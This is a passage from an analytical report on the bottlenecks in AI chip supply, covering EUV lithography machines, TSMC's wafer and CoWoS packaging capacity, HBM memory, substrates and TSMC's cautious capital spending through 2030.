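Most of the machines ASML ships in 2030 won't make many wafers that year, because customers need months to install them. ASML's July plan, with 110 machines again in 2029, would put about 645 in use by the end of 2029.

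| Assumption changed | Patel's value | New value | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 |
| AI's share of EUV time | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 91 | 243 |
| Exposures per leading-edge logic wafer | 20 | 25 | 176 |
| Exposures per memory wafer | just under 5 | 7 | 168 |
| Machines in use | 700 | 645 | 184 |
| All five | | | 84 |

AI's share affects Patel's result the most. Raising it from 30 to 80 percent would increase the result from 60 to 160 gigawatts, while each of the other changes shifts it by less than a quarter. Faster machines roughly offset the extra exposures, and N2 would need far more than 25 exposures to matter as much as AI's share.

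With all five changes, EUV machines could supply 84 gigawatts a year, enough for the low demand case for 2030 (52 gigawatts) but not the middle one (100). Meeting the middle case would require about 60 percent of EUV time for AI, and even all of it wouldn't be enough for the high case (208). If each gigawatt takes 40,000 wafers rather than 55,000, the same machines could supply 98 gigawatts a year.

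AI companies could probably buy a larger share if they needed one, because they can pay far more than phone makers for the same hour of machine time. Patel puts the price of an EUV machine at $300 million to $400 million, so the 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt itself, and the machines last for many years. heise's *Lithography systems* gives a much lower price of €170 million to €200 million for a standard machine.

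### When EUV becomes the limit

Patel expects other bottlenecks in 2026 and 2027, including the fabs themselves, before EUV becomes the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. ASML's comments supported that sequence at first. Customers need a finished cleanroom before they can install an EUV machine, and according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* (2026), ASML's managers said in January that the readiness of customers' fabs was one of the main things that would determine near-term deliveries.

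TSMC has become less confident over the year. In July, Wendell Huang said that TSMC always planned with its equipment suppliers well in advance and so did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. In October he mentioned this early planning again but conceded that equipment supply was tight. 张's record of his October remarks doesn't include the assurance about bottlenecks.

ASML changed its position in the same three months. In July, an analyst asked Fouquet whether 85 and 110 machines would meet demand. He said yes, but added that demand was still changing. His October statement puts the start of the shortage in 2027, a year earlier than Patel expected.

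A shortage at ASML would not necessarily cause one at TSMC, which may have ordered machines early enough. It is hard to tell how many machines TSMC will get because ASML doesn't publish sales by customer. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that Taiwan took 22 percent of all ASML's machines in 2025. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* puts Taiwan's share of system sales in the first quarter of 2026 at 23 percent, compared with 45 percent for South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so a better comparison excludes China, which raises Taiwan's share to around 30 percent.

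By the estimates in the previous section, TSMC will make about 1 million more N3 wafers and 1.1 million more N2 wafers in 2028 than in 2026. At 20 exposures per N3 wafer and 25 per N2 wafer, the additional wafers need about 48 million exposures a year. That takes 80 machines at the speed Patel gives, or 58 at the speed assumed for the newer generation. Because installation takes some months, these machines would have to come mostly from the about 150 that ASML plans to ship in 2026 and 2027. TSMC would need 40 to 55 percent of those shipments.

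Taiwan's 30 percent looks too low for this, but it is a poor measure of TSMC's share of EUV machines because it includes DUV machines and Micron's memory fabs in Taiwan, and leaves out the machines TSMC is installing in Arizona. TSMC can also reuse N5 machines and buy upgrades. Still, memory makers are increasing their purchases much faster. ASML expects its sales for memory to grow by 75 percent in 2026, compared with 25 percent for advanced logic.

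TSMC can probably equip the fabs it plans to open in 2027, since it must have ordered most of the machines already. Construction and installation are more likely to delay those fabs. The supply of EUV machines will matter more for any capacity TSMC wants to add for 2028 beyond its current plan. A fab that it could build in two years might then have to wait for machines.

A September report suggests that TSMC has been adding a lot of equipment. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026) reports that C.C. Wei said at SEMICON Taiwan, a trade fair, that TSMC's estimates of the equipment it needs had nearly doubled within two quarters. The report is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese article, and it calls Wei the co-chief operating officer, though he is TSMC's chairman and chief executive. Either the name or the job title is wrong, so the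 remark may well come from another TSMC executive.

The headline also describes estimates as orders. TSMC kept its 2026 investment budget unchanged in October, so a doubling can only refer to equipment for later years, and the article doesn't specify which years or which machines. A doubling would fit the change in ASML's statements between July and October, and something like it probably happened. But the claim is too vague to use in a forecast of TSMC's output.

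### Other equipment

About 50 of the 70 lithography rounds on an N3 wafer use DUV. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts ASML's planned capacity for immersion DUV machines at 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028, up from 130 in 2026. That is the same growth rate as for EUV, and ASML's October warning wasn't limited to EUV. A shortage of DUV machines could therefore delay a fab too, though TSMC can use machine time on its N7 lines.

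Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the main suppliers of etching machines and of deposition machines, which add thin films to the wafer. A fab needs many more of these machines than EUV machines, but they are simpler, and several companies can make most types. Customers usually wait six months to a year for them, though some waited up to 18 months during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Building a fab takes longer than 18 months, so TSMC can order these machines after construction has begun.

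Inspection machines detect defects and check whether the layers line up. KLA is the largest supplier, and ASML also makes them. Newer nodes need more checks per wafer, so demand for inspection rises faster than the number of wafers. ASML expects its combined sales of DUV and inspection machines to grow by about 25 percent in 2026. A late inspection machine does less harm than a late EUV machine because the fab can check fewer wafers until it arrives, though finding the causes of poor yield then takes longer.

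### Why TSMC is waiting until 2030 for High-NA

Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light a machine's optics can gather. High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for low-NA machines, so they can print lines about 40 percent narrower. A chipmaker can get the same result on a low-NA machine by splitting a pattern between two or more exposures, but that takes more machine time and adds chances for error.

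In October, Wei said that TSMC would start using High-NA in 2030, because by then the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for mass production. A High-NA machine costs around €350 million according to heise, about twice as much as a standard one. It pays off only if it replaces enough exposures and runs reliably. Fouquet also links cost to maturity, arguing that High-NA will be cheaper than multiple low-NA exposures once it is as mature as low-NA. He says ASML is still working on this.

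Intel has adopted High-NA ahead of TSMC and uses it to make some of its Core Ultra processors. ASML presents this as proof that the machine is ready for production. When an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind, Wei answered that adopting the machine later didn't put TSMC at a disadvantage. TSMC has far more to lose than Intel from an unreliable machine because so many customers depend on TSMC's advanced nodes.

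High-NA machines are also harder to use for large AI dies, because their optics halve the field, the area printed in one exposure, to 26 by 16.5 millimetres (429 square millimetres). The machine has to print an 800-square-millimetre die in two halves that join exactly. A larger mask would restore the full field, and Wei said that TSMC plans to move to 12-inch masks in 2031. High-NA may therefore be useful for phone chips sooner than for the biggest AI dies.

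Because of the delay, TSMC has to make A14 wafers on low-NA machines for at least the first two years, including any layers that need more than one exposure. This adds to demand for machines that are already short. But ASML couldn't supply many High-NA machines much sooner anyway. It plans about 10 for 2027, and larger shipments are expected only from 2028, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

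## Advanced packaging and memory

Packaging needs no EUV machines, which is one reason TSMC has expanded it faster than wafer production. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But packaging was in short supply again by the summer of 2026, and the memory in each package may soon be harder to get than the packaging.

### How CoWoS works

The name chip-on-wafer-on-substrate gives the order of the work. TSMC attaches chips to a wafer, then attaches pieces of that wafer to a substrate, the board that connects the package to the rest of the server. I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* dates the method to 2012. The main steps are:

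1. **Make the interposer.** In the original version, CoWoS-S, this is a layer of silicon with fine wiring on top and copper-filled holes running through it. In CoWoS-L, it is mostly resin and wiring, with small silicon bridges only where neighboring dies need very dense connections. According to DRAMeXchange, Nvidia's Blackwell moved much of the demand to CoWoS-L.
2. **Mount the dies.** Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer. Each sits on thousands of tiny solder bumps, which melt and form the connections. Resin then fills the gaps.
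3. **Cut the wafer.** TSMC grinds down the back, adds larger bumps there, and cuts the wafer into separate pieces.
4. **Attach each piece to a substrate.** A metal lid or stiffener helps to keep the package flat and carry heat away.
5. **Test the finished package.**

Silicon, resin and copper expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can bend and break its connections. TSMC seems to have this under control at current sizes. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that more than 98 percent of packages worked. Better yields could therefore add only about 2 percent to output, and any further increase has to come from more packaging lines.

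### Why larger packages use more capacity

Engineers measure an interposer's size in exposure fields. One field is 858 square millimetres, the area a lithography machine can print at once. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was producing five-field packages in volume and developing 9- and 14-field versions. TrendForce reported that a 9.5-field version was due to enter mass production in 2027.

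Large square interposers leave a lot of unused space at the edge of a round wafer. The counts below assume the interposers are in straight rows and the wafer has an unusable 3 mm rim. The last column gives counts for a 310 by 310 mm panel, which TSMC wants to use later in place of the wafer.

| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Interposers per 300 mm wafer | Interposers per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
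| 3.3 fields | 2,800 | 16 | 25 |
| 5 fields | 4,300 | 12 | 16 |
| 9 fields | 7,700 | 5 | 9 |
| 14 fields | 12,000 | 2 | 4 |

Enlarging the interposer from five fields to nine reduces the total interposer area per wafer from 60 fields to 45, so TSMC needs a third more packaging wafers to package the same amount of silicon. At 14 fields the total drops to 28, and TSMC would need more than twice as many wafers as at five fields. The number of packages per wafer falls by more than half between five and nine fields, but that overstates the loss because a nine-field package holds nearly twice as many dies and memory stacks.

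These are upper limits for an idealized shape. Real interposers are often rectangular, and a one-millimetre difference in size can change the count by several.

### How fast packaging has grown

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The first three rows below are estimates Epoch AI took from SemiWiki and TrendForce, and the growth figures use the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
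|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 115,000–140,000 | 1.8 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 170,000–200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 1.4 times |

TrendForce cites institutional investors for the 2026 range and the lower figure for 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the higher 2027 figure to market chatter. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) presents the 260,000 for 2028 as TSMC's plan, while 정 describes it only as under discussion. Both rely on Taiwanese media and appeared within two days of each other, so the figure may come from a single source.

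Packaging capacity grows faster than wafer output mainly because it is easier to add. An interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so older lithography machines can print it, and the process has far fewer steps. The buildings also have to meet less strict requirements. In 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux to use for packaging, but the building could not have been used for an N3 fab.

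Packaging also costs less to expand than advanced nodes. On TSMC's July call, Wendell Huang said that 10 to 20 percent of the 2026 investment budget would go to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is $6 billion to $13 billion in total, in a year when CoWoS capacity is nearly doubling. Advanced nodes get 70 to 80 percent of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion.

Packaging machines arrive sooner than EUV machines, but in July Chen put the wait at seven to nine months or more and reported that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders. A machine ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 or later, and technicians would still have to install it. TSMC can correct a packaging shortage in about a year, half the time a new fab takes, but it can't do much within a quarter or two.

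### Who used the packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90 percent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

Epoch AI estimated the CoWoS supply by drawing a straight line between the year-end capacities and adding up the monthly values. It counted capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025 to allow for the eight-week lag before shipment, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. For HBM, it started from Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and shifted the period in the same way to get about $31.6 billion.

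On the demand side, Epoch AI used financial filings and analyst reports to estimate how many accelerators each company sold. It added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD had put into inventory, then multiplied by the interposer area and memory that each accelerator model needs. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gave each one a range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and reported the median result.

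The weakest step is probably estimating the number of accelerators, because companies report revenue rather than how many chips they sell. Prices differ between chip generations, so a wrong guess about the mix changes the count. Epoch AI also left out inventories at Google and Amazon, which makes those two companies' share look a little too small.

A 90 percent share doesn't prove there was a shortage, because few products besides AI accelerators need CoWoS or HBM. The four companies would have used most of the supply even if there had been plenty of both. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025) provides better evidence, citing a Taiwanese newspaper report that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and MediaTek had booked all of TSMC's capacity for both versions of CoWoS.

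The shares are more useful for showing where extra supply could come from. AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but CoWoS had no comparable group of non-AI customers to outbid. HBM falls in between, because hardly anyone outside AI buys it, but memory makers can produce more of it by making less ordinary memory.

### Packaging in 2026: easing or tightening?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing and called wafer production the dominant bottleneck. Four months later, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

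Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, so he had a reason to sound relaxed about losing some orders. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and gains if another company packages dies TSMC made. But he had no obvious reason to invent a shortage that would send customers to Intel.

Later reports support him. Chen still listed CoWoS as in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that TSMC was considering raising the price by up to 20 percent, which TSMC had not confirmed. It also reported that packaging equipment took eight months to arrive. In late November, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that the lines were still full.

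Both statements may have been right at the time. TSMC sizes its packaging lines for the number of dies it expects to make, and in 2026 it probably made more than it had planned for. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of the year, and N2 was ramping quickly. AI data centers also began to need many more CPUs, some of which use the same kind of packaging. If TSMC had ordered packaging machines for fewer dies, it couldn't have caught up before 2027.

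Like higher N3 prices, the reported increase in packaging prices would do little to reduce demand. Management expected packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of 2026 revenue, according to StatementDog. TSMC's revenue is on track for about $176 billion, so 13 percent would be about $23 billion. Spread over at least 20 gigawatts of AI chips, that is no more than $1.2 billion per gigawatt. A 20 percent increase would add about $230 million to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt.

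### Help from other packaging companies

ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States are large companies that package and test chips for others. Both can do work similar to CoWoS, as can SPIL, which ASE owns. For example, according to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China when it learned that the United States would allow the exports.

More of this outsourced packaging is now for CPUs. According to DIGITIMES, TSMC gives accelerators priority on its CoWoS lines, so designers of server CPUs are taking their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. ASE and SPIL will have more capacity for this kind of packaging than Amkor for the first time in 2027. ASE's own method, FOCoS, connects dies through stacked wiring layers. ASE started with three or six layers and now offers up to 12, according to TrendForce.

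Moving CPUs elsewhere frees CoWoS capacity for accelerators without requalifying any accelerators. AsiaAI.FYI also reports that Nvidia and cloud companies are turning to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips on older nodes. UMC can't make AI processors, but it can easily make interposers.

Intel's alternative, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), puts small pieces of silicon inside the substrate, under the edges of neighboring dies. The dies sit directly on the substrate without an interposer, which avoids the waste of cutting interposers from round wafers.

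According to DRAMeXchange, EMIB packages bend less, cost less at large sizes and can already reach six exposure fields, with 8 to 12 expected in 2026 and 2027. But the bridges have room for fewer wires, so less data can pass between dies, and signals take slightly longer. Custom chip designers such as Google and Amazon can accept these drawbacks more easily than Nvidia or AMD can. Chiam and colleagues say Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB to some degree for their TPU and Trainium chips.

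Wei said in October that he believed only TSMC was producing five-field packages in volume. That may be consistent with the six fields for EMIB, since a method can support a size before any customer orders it in large numbers. TrendForce notes that the performance and reliability of EMIB-T, the version AI companies want most, are still unproven at scale. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in the summer that the company was focusing on high-volume production for customers' 2027 launches.

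DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud data centers in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. Other companies would package the remaining 3.7 million or so, raising the total by 17 percent over what TSMC packages alone. TSMC's own planned expansion adds much more.

The forecast is at least consistent with the capacity figures. If CoWoS capacity rises steadily from about 130,000 wafers a month to 185,000 during 2027, TSMC will process 1.9 million wafers that year. Packaging 22.3 million accelerators would then require about 12 accelerators per wafer, which is how many five-field interposers fit on one. Some of the wafers will go to CPUs and switches, but many accelerators are smaller than five fields, so more of them fit on each wafer, which partly offsets the loss.

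TSMC's panel-based packaging, called chip-on-panel-on-substrate (CoPoS), will help later. A panel has 36 percent more area than a wafer and holds 80 percent more nine-field interposers, as the table above shows, because square interposers waste less space on a square panel than on a round wafer. But large panels bend more, and TSMC's suppliers have to develop new machines to handle them. LEDinside's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* gives TrendForce's schedule of pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. If a panel line takes a year to ramp, CoPoS will add very little capacity before 2029.

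### Why high-bandwidth memory uses so many wafers

Thousands of vertical copper wires connect the memory chips (DRAM) in an HBM stack. The wires take up space on every chip, and one bad chip or connection can ruin a stack. If adding each chip succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack of 12 works 89 percent of the time and a stack of 16 works 85 percent of the time. In its *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report*, TechInsights expects the move to stacks of 16 to increase both yield and heat problems.

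For these reasons, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four in 2026 as the industry moved to HBM4, the generation Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027.

Their figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 9 percent of all DRAM bits. Because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, that 9 percent takes up 22 to 28 percent of the world's DRAM wafers. Ordinary memory is expensive in 2026 partly because HBM has displaced so much of its production.

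Demand for HBM is rising faster than the number of accelerators because each accelerator carries more of it. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell, and AMD's MI400 has 50 percent more than the MI350. Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of 8 memory dies to stacks of 12. The biggest increase is for Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next version, which Chiam and colleagues expect to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Nvidia announced it with four large processor dies instead of two, so memory per processor die would about double.

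Speed requirements also reduce the supply of HBM4. Nvidia wants each connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and many of the stacks that suppliers make are too slow. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were getting closer to this target, while Micron was behind. There are only three suppliers, so trouble at one affects a large part of the market.

AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Each of the 36 CPUs in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation, for a total of about 55,000 gigabytes. The rack's 72 accelerators have about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM. HBM uses four times the wafer area per gigabyte, so it takes 60 percent of the rack's memory wafers. An AI company that persuades a supplier to switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM therefore makes the ordinary memory for the same racks harder to get.

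### What it would take to get more HBM

Until 2026, memory makers earned more from HBM than from other DRAM, which gave them a clear reason to expand HBM production. Prices of ordinary memory have since risen so far that its profit margins match or exceed those on HBM under existing contracts. In July, Wei mentioned a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, which is well above TSMC's. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to offer higher prices for HBM in the negotiations for 2027.

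AI companies can afford to pay more for memory than phone makers can. A gigawatt of Rubins, about 350,000 accelerators, needs roughly 100 million gigabytes of HBM. At an assumed $15 a gigabyte, that costs $1.5 billion, and doubling the price would raise the cost of the whole gigawatt by only 3 percent. AI companies can probably take over memory wafers much as they took over N3 wafers, but memory makers first have to install equipment to drill the vertical connections and to stack and test the chips.

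Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free only limited capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent drop in consumer shipments would release memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would make only enough HBM to meet 20 to 27 percent of that demand. The drop they expected, 10 to 15 percent, would free enough wafers to meet 8 to 16 percent, and they thought memory makers had already planned for it.

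Larger increases require new fabs. The three suppliers had announced these dates by early 2026:

- **SK Hynix** opened a new cleanroom in Cheongju, South Korea, in late 2025, mainly for HBM. It planned to open the first one at its much larger site in Yongin in early 2027.
- **Micron** expected the first wafers from its new fab in Idaho in mid-2027.
- **Samsung** planned to start production at its next fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028.

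Since then, record profits have given all three the money and the motive to expand faster, and their large orders for lithography machines suggest they are trying. But DRAM wafers take months to process, stacking and testing add more time, and customers then have to approve the result, so memory from a fab that opens in mid-2027 will mostly go into accelerators that ship in 2028.

### Substrates and glass cloth

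The substrate under a CoWoS package has a stiff core of resin and woven glass cloth, with layers of wiring on both sides separated by thin insulating sheets called ABF. As packages grow, their substrates need more area and more layers, and a flaw anywhere can ruin the whole substrate. They also need glass cloth that barely expands when heated, most of which is made by one Japanese company, Nittobo.

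SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce found the CoWoS shortage, which began in 2023, had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and important raw materials by May 2026. On TSMC's October call, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked Wei what might keep customers from using TSMC's chips, and named ABF, HBM, packaging and power.

This is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that substrates limit the total number of accelerators. AI packages use a small share of the world's substrates and glass cloth, and their designers can pay more than the makers of PCs and network equipment, who are therefore likely to run short first. The risk that substrates will limit accelerator output grows if Intel's EMIB succeeds, because EMIB replaces the interposer with a larger substrate that is harder to make. Intel would then relieve TSMC's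 packaging lines but increase demand on substrate makers.

### Which part sets the limit in each year

The table compares growth in the three main inputs. For wafers, it assumes that AI chips continue to use 86 percent of N3 wafers after 2026, use 20 percent of N2 wafers in 2027 and 40 percent in 2028, and gradually move off N5. CoWoS capacity is the average over each year. The HBM row shows how much HBM those wafers would require. It assumes that memory per die stays the same in 2027 and is 50 percent higher in 2028, when about half of new accelerators might have as much memory per die as Rubin Ultra.

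| Multiple of 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| CoWoS capacity | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| HBM needed | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| The same, as a share of all DRAM wafers made in 2026 | 25% | 42% | 82% |

N3 wafer supply was the main limit in the first half of 2026, and by July packaging had become a main limit too. HBM supply was tight throughout, but I know of no sign that finished dies piled up for lack of it.

 

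For 2027, wafers and packaging grow at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if TSMC plans them together, and outside packagers can cover the small difference. HBM looks harder to expand, because memory makers would have to raise its share of their wafers from about a quarter to about two-fifths while most of their new fabs are not yet producing. HBM is therefore the most likely limit in 2027, but only by a narrow margin. If the 2027 contracts set a high enough price for HBM, memory makers could shift enough wafers to it to make N3 wafers and CoWoS the main limits again.

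The gap is wider in 2028. If new fabs and denser chips raised the DRAM industry's total output by 30 percent, HBM would still need 63 percent of it. Packaging could also fall behind if many designs move to nine fields. If half of CoWoS wafers carried packages of that size, the multiple would fall from 2.2 to about 1.9, and EMIB would have to cover the shortfall because panels will arrive too late. But designers can respond to a memory shortage more easily than to a shortage of processor dies, because they can ship accelerators with less HBM than planned. These accelerators would run large models less efficiently, so part of the shortage would reduce chip performance instead of the number of chips shipped.

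## Why TSMC invests cautiously

TSMC could afford to build faster than it does. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to 张. That was twice its capital budget for the year. In the third quarter, it invested less than half of the cash its business generated. An equipment shortage limits how much capacity TSMC can add before 2028, but the 2026 wafer shortage also results from how little it chose to invest in 2023 and 2024.

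### What TSMC has spent

| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.9 | 43% |
| 2020 | 17.2 | 38% |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 33% |
| 2026 (budget) | 60–64 | about 35% |

TSMC's capital spending fell by 16 percent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by another 2 percent in 2024. The 2026 budget is a record in dollars, but the company is investing a much smaller share of its revenue than it did in 2021. At the 2021 share, it would be spending about $93 billion.

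TSMC set its 2026 budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January and raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. In TSMC's transcript of the July call, Wei attributes the increase mainly to rising demand and secondly to more expensive machines, so part of the extra $8 billion pays for higher prices rather than more capacity. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

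Analysts expect another large increase in TSMC's capital spending in 2027. 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元* gives Bank of America's November forecast as $83 billion and the average forecast as about $80 billion. Deutsche Bank expects $84 billion, according to 金融界's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, saying only that it will spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

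Some of that money won't produce any wafers this decade. 许 reports in *高盛上调台积电2028年资本开支至980亿美元* that Goldman raised its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by a combined $23 billion without changing its forecasts for N3 and N2 capacity. The increase was for costlier equipment and early spending on a possible Texas fab, which Goldman doesn't expect to start production until after 2032. Newer nodes also need more investment per wafer. In January, Wendell Huang said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost even more.

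TSMC's board has approved much more spending than the annual budget. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) adds up four approvals during the year, and Bank of America calculates that the total is 116 percent higher than in 2025. These approvals allow TSMC to order buildings and machines that it will pay for over several years, so they support the high forecasts for 2027 and 2028 but don't measure spending in 2026.

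TSMC's customers have increased their spending faster than TSMC has. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October 2026, total as much as $740 billion. That is an increase of up to 80 percent, compared with 52 percent for TSMC. In 2022, TSMC invested about 24 cents for every dollar these four companies invested, and in 2026 it is investing about 8 cents.

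The comparison is rough, because the cloud companies also pay for buildings, power equipment, expensive memory and Nvidia's profits. A fab also keeps producing for many years, so TSMC doesn't have to match its customers' growth in spending each year. But the ratio fell by two-thirds in four years, which suggests that the cloud companies became confident about AI earlier than TSMC did.

### Why the effect comes years later

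TSMC's spending in 2026 will have most of its effect from 2028, so the capacity it adds in any year mostly reflects budgets from two or three years earlier. The table applies that lag to TSMC's spending, using Bank of America's forecast for 2027 and Goldman's forecast of $98 billion for 2028.

| New capacity in | Mostly paid for in | Average spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2023–2024 | $30 billion |
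| 2027 | 2024–2025 | $35 billion |
| 2028 | 2025–2026 | $51 billion |
| 2029 | 2026–2027 | $73 billion |
| 2030 | 2027–2028 | $91 billion |

This spending adds to existing capacity, so tripling it doesn't triple output. It does explain why Wei hoped in January that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029 rather than sooner.

The lag is shorter for machines that go into a finished building. According to an August Bank of America report summarized in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元* (謝, 2026), buildings and cleanrooms made up 35 percent of the spending the board approved over the previous twelve months, down from an average of 47 percent in 2024 and 2025. TSMC is therefore spending a larger share on machines, and some of its 2026 spending may produce wafers in 2027.

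### The case for caution

When a phone maker sells fewer phones, it buys fewer parts. A foundry with fewer orders saves some money on chemicals and electricity, but it has already paid for the fab and the machines, and it still needs most of its engineers to keep them running. Its cost per wafer therefore rises just when its customers can demand lower prices.

TSMC has been left with idle capacity after past surges in demand. In 2001, after the dot-com boom, it used only about half of its capacity. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it announced that it would invest $100 billion over three years. It spent about $97 billion, and by the third year more than a quarter of its capacity was idle. When an analyst asked for a similar three-year figure in July 2026, Huang declined to give one.

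Customers' forecasts are a poor guide to demand because they can't all come true. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose Nvidia, Google and AMD are competing to supply the same 10 gigawatts of data centers and expect to win 6, 4 and 2 gigawatts. Their forecasts add up to 12 gigawatts, even though each company is honest. In a shortage, customers also have a reason to ask for more than they need, since they expect to receive only part of what they ask for.

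Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster". TSMC's accounts suggest that "disaster" is too strong a word. When a quarter of its capacity was idle in 2023, its gross margin fell from about 60 to 54 percent, which is still high for a manufacturer. Its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 58.7 percent, so its revenue could fall by more than half before it made an operating loss, even if its costs stayed the same.

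Future fabs will raise those costs. 謝 reports that Bank of America expects depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines, to grow by about 20 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. If all of TSMC's costs grew that fast for three years while revenue stayed flat, its operating margin would fall to just under 30 percent. The halved profits would upset shareholders, but TSMC would easily survive.

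### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC compares two estimates of demand. For one, it adds up its customers' product plans, which it knows two to three years ahead. For the other, it uses the size of the whole market to estimate how many chips that market could absorb.

Wei also talks to the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips. Before setting the January budget, he spent three to four months asking them what they used AI for and whether it made money. One told him that AI had helped its social media business attract more users. He also checked their finances and concluded that "they are very rich". According to TSMC's transcript, the company also looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. By July it was tracking the construction of individual data centers to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own staff to inspect sites in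 the United States.

These inspections are good evidence about demand over the next year or so. They are much weaker evidence about 2029, when a fab that TSMC starts building now would open, because many of the data centers that would use that fab's chips are still only plans. In July, Wei said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. TSMC has to rely on judgment about demand that far ahead, so its attitude to risk matters more.

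### How much capacity should TSMC build?

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Too few papers mean lost sales, and unsold papers are worthless by evening.

One more paper is worth ordering as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. If *p* is the probability that demand will not exceed the order, the seller should stop where (1 − *p*) × lost profit = *p* × loss on an unsold paper. For a foundry, this becomes:

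***p* = lost profit per missing wafer ÷ (lost profit per missing wafer + loss per idle wafer)**

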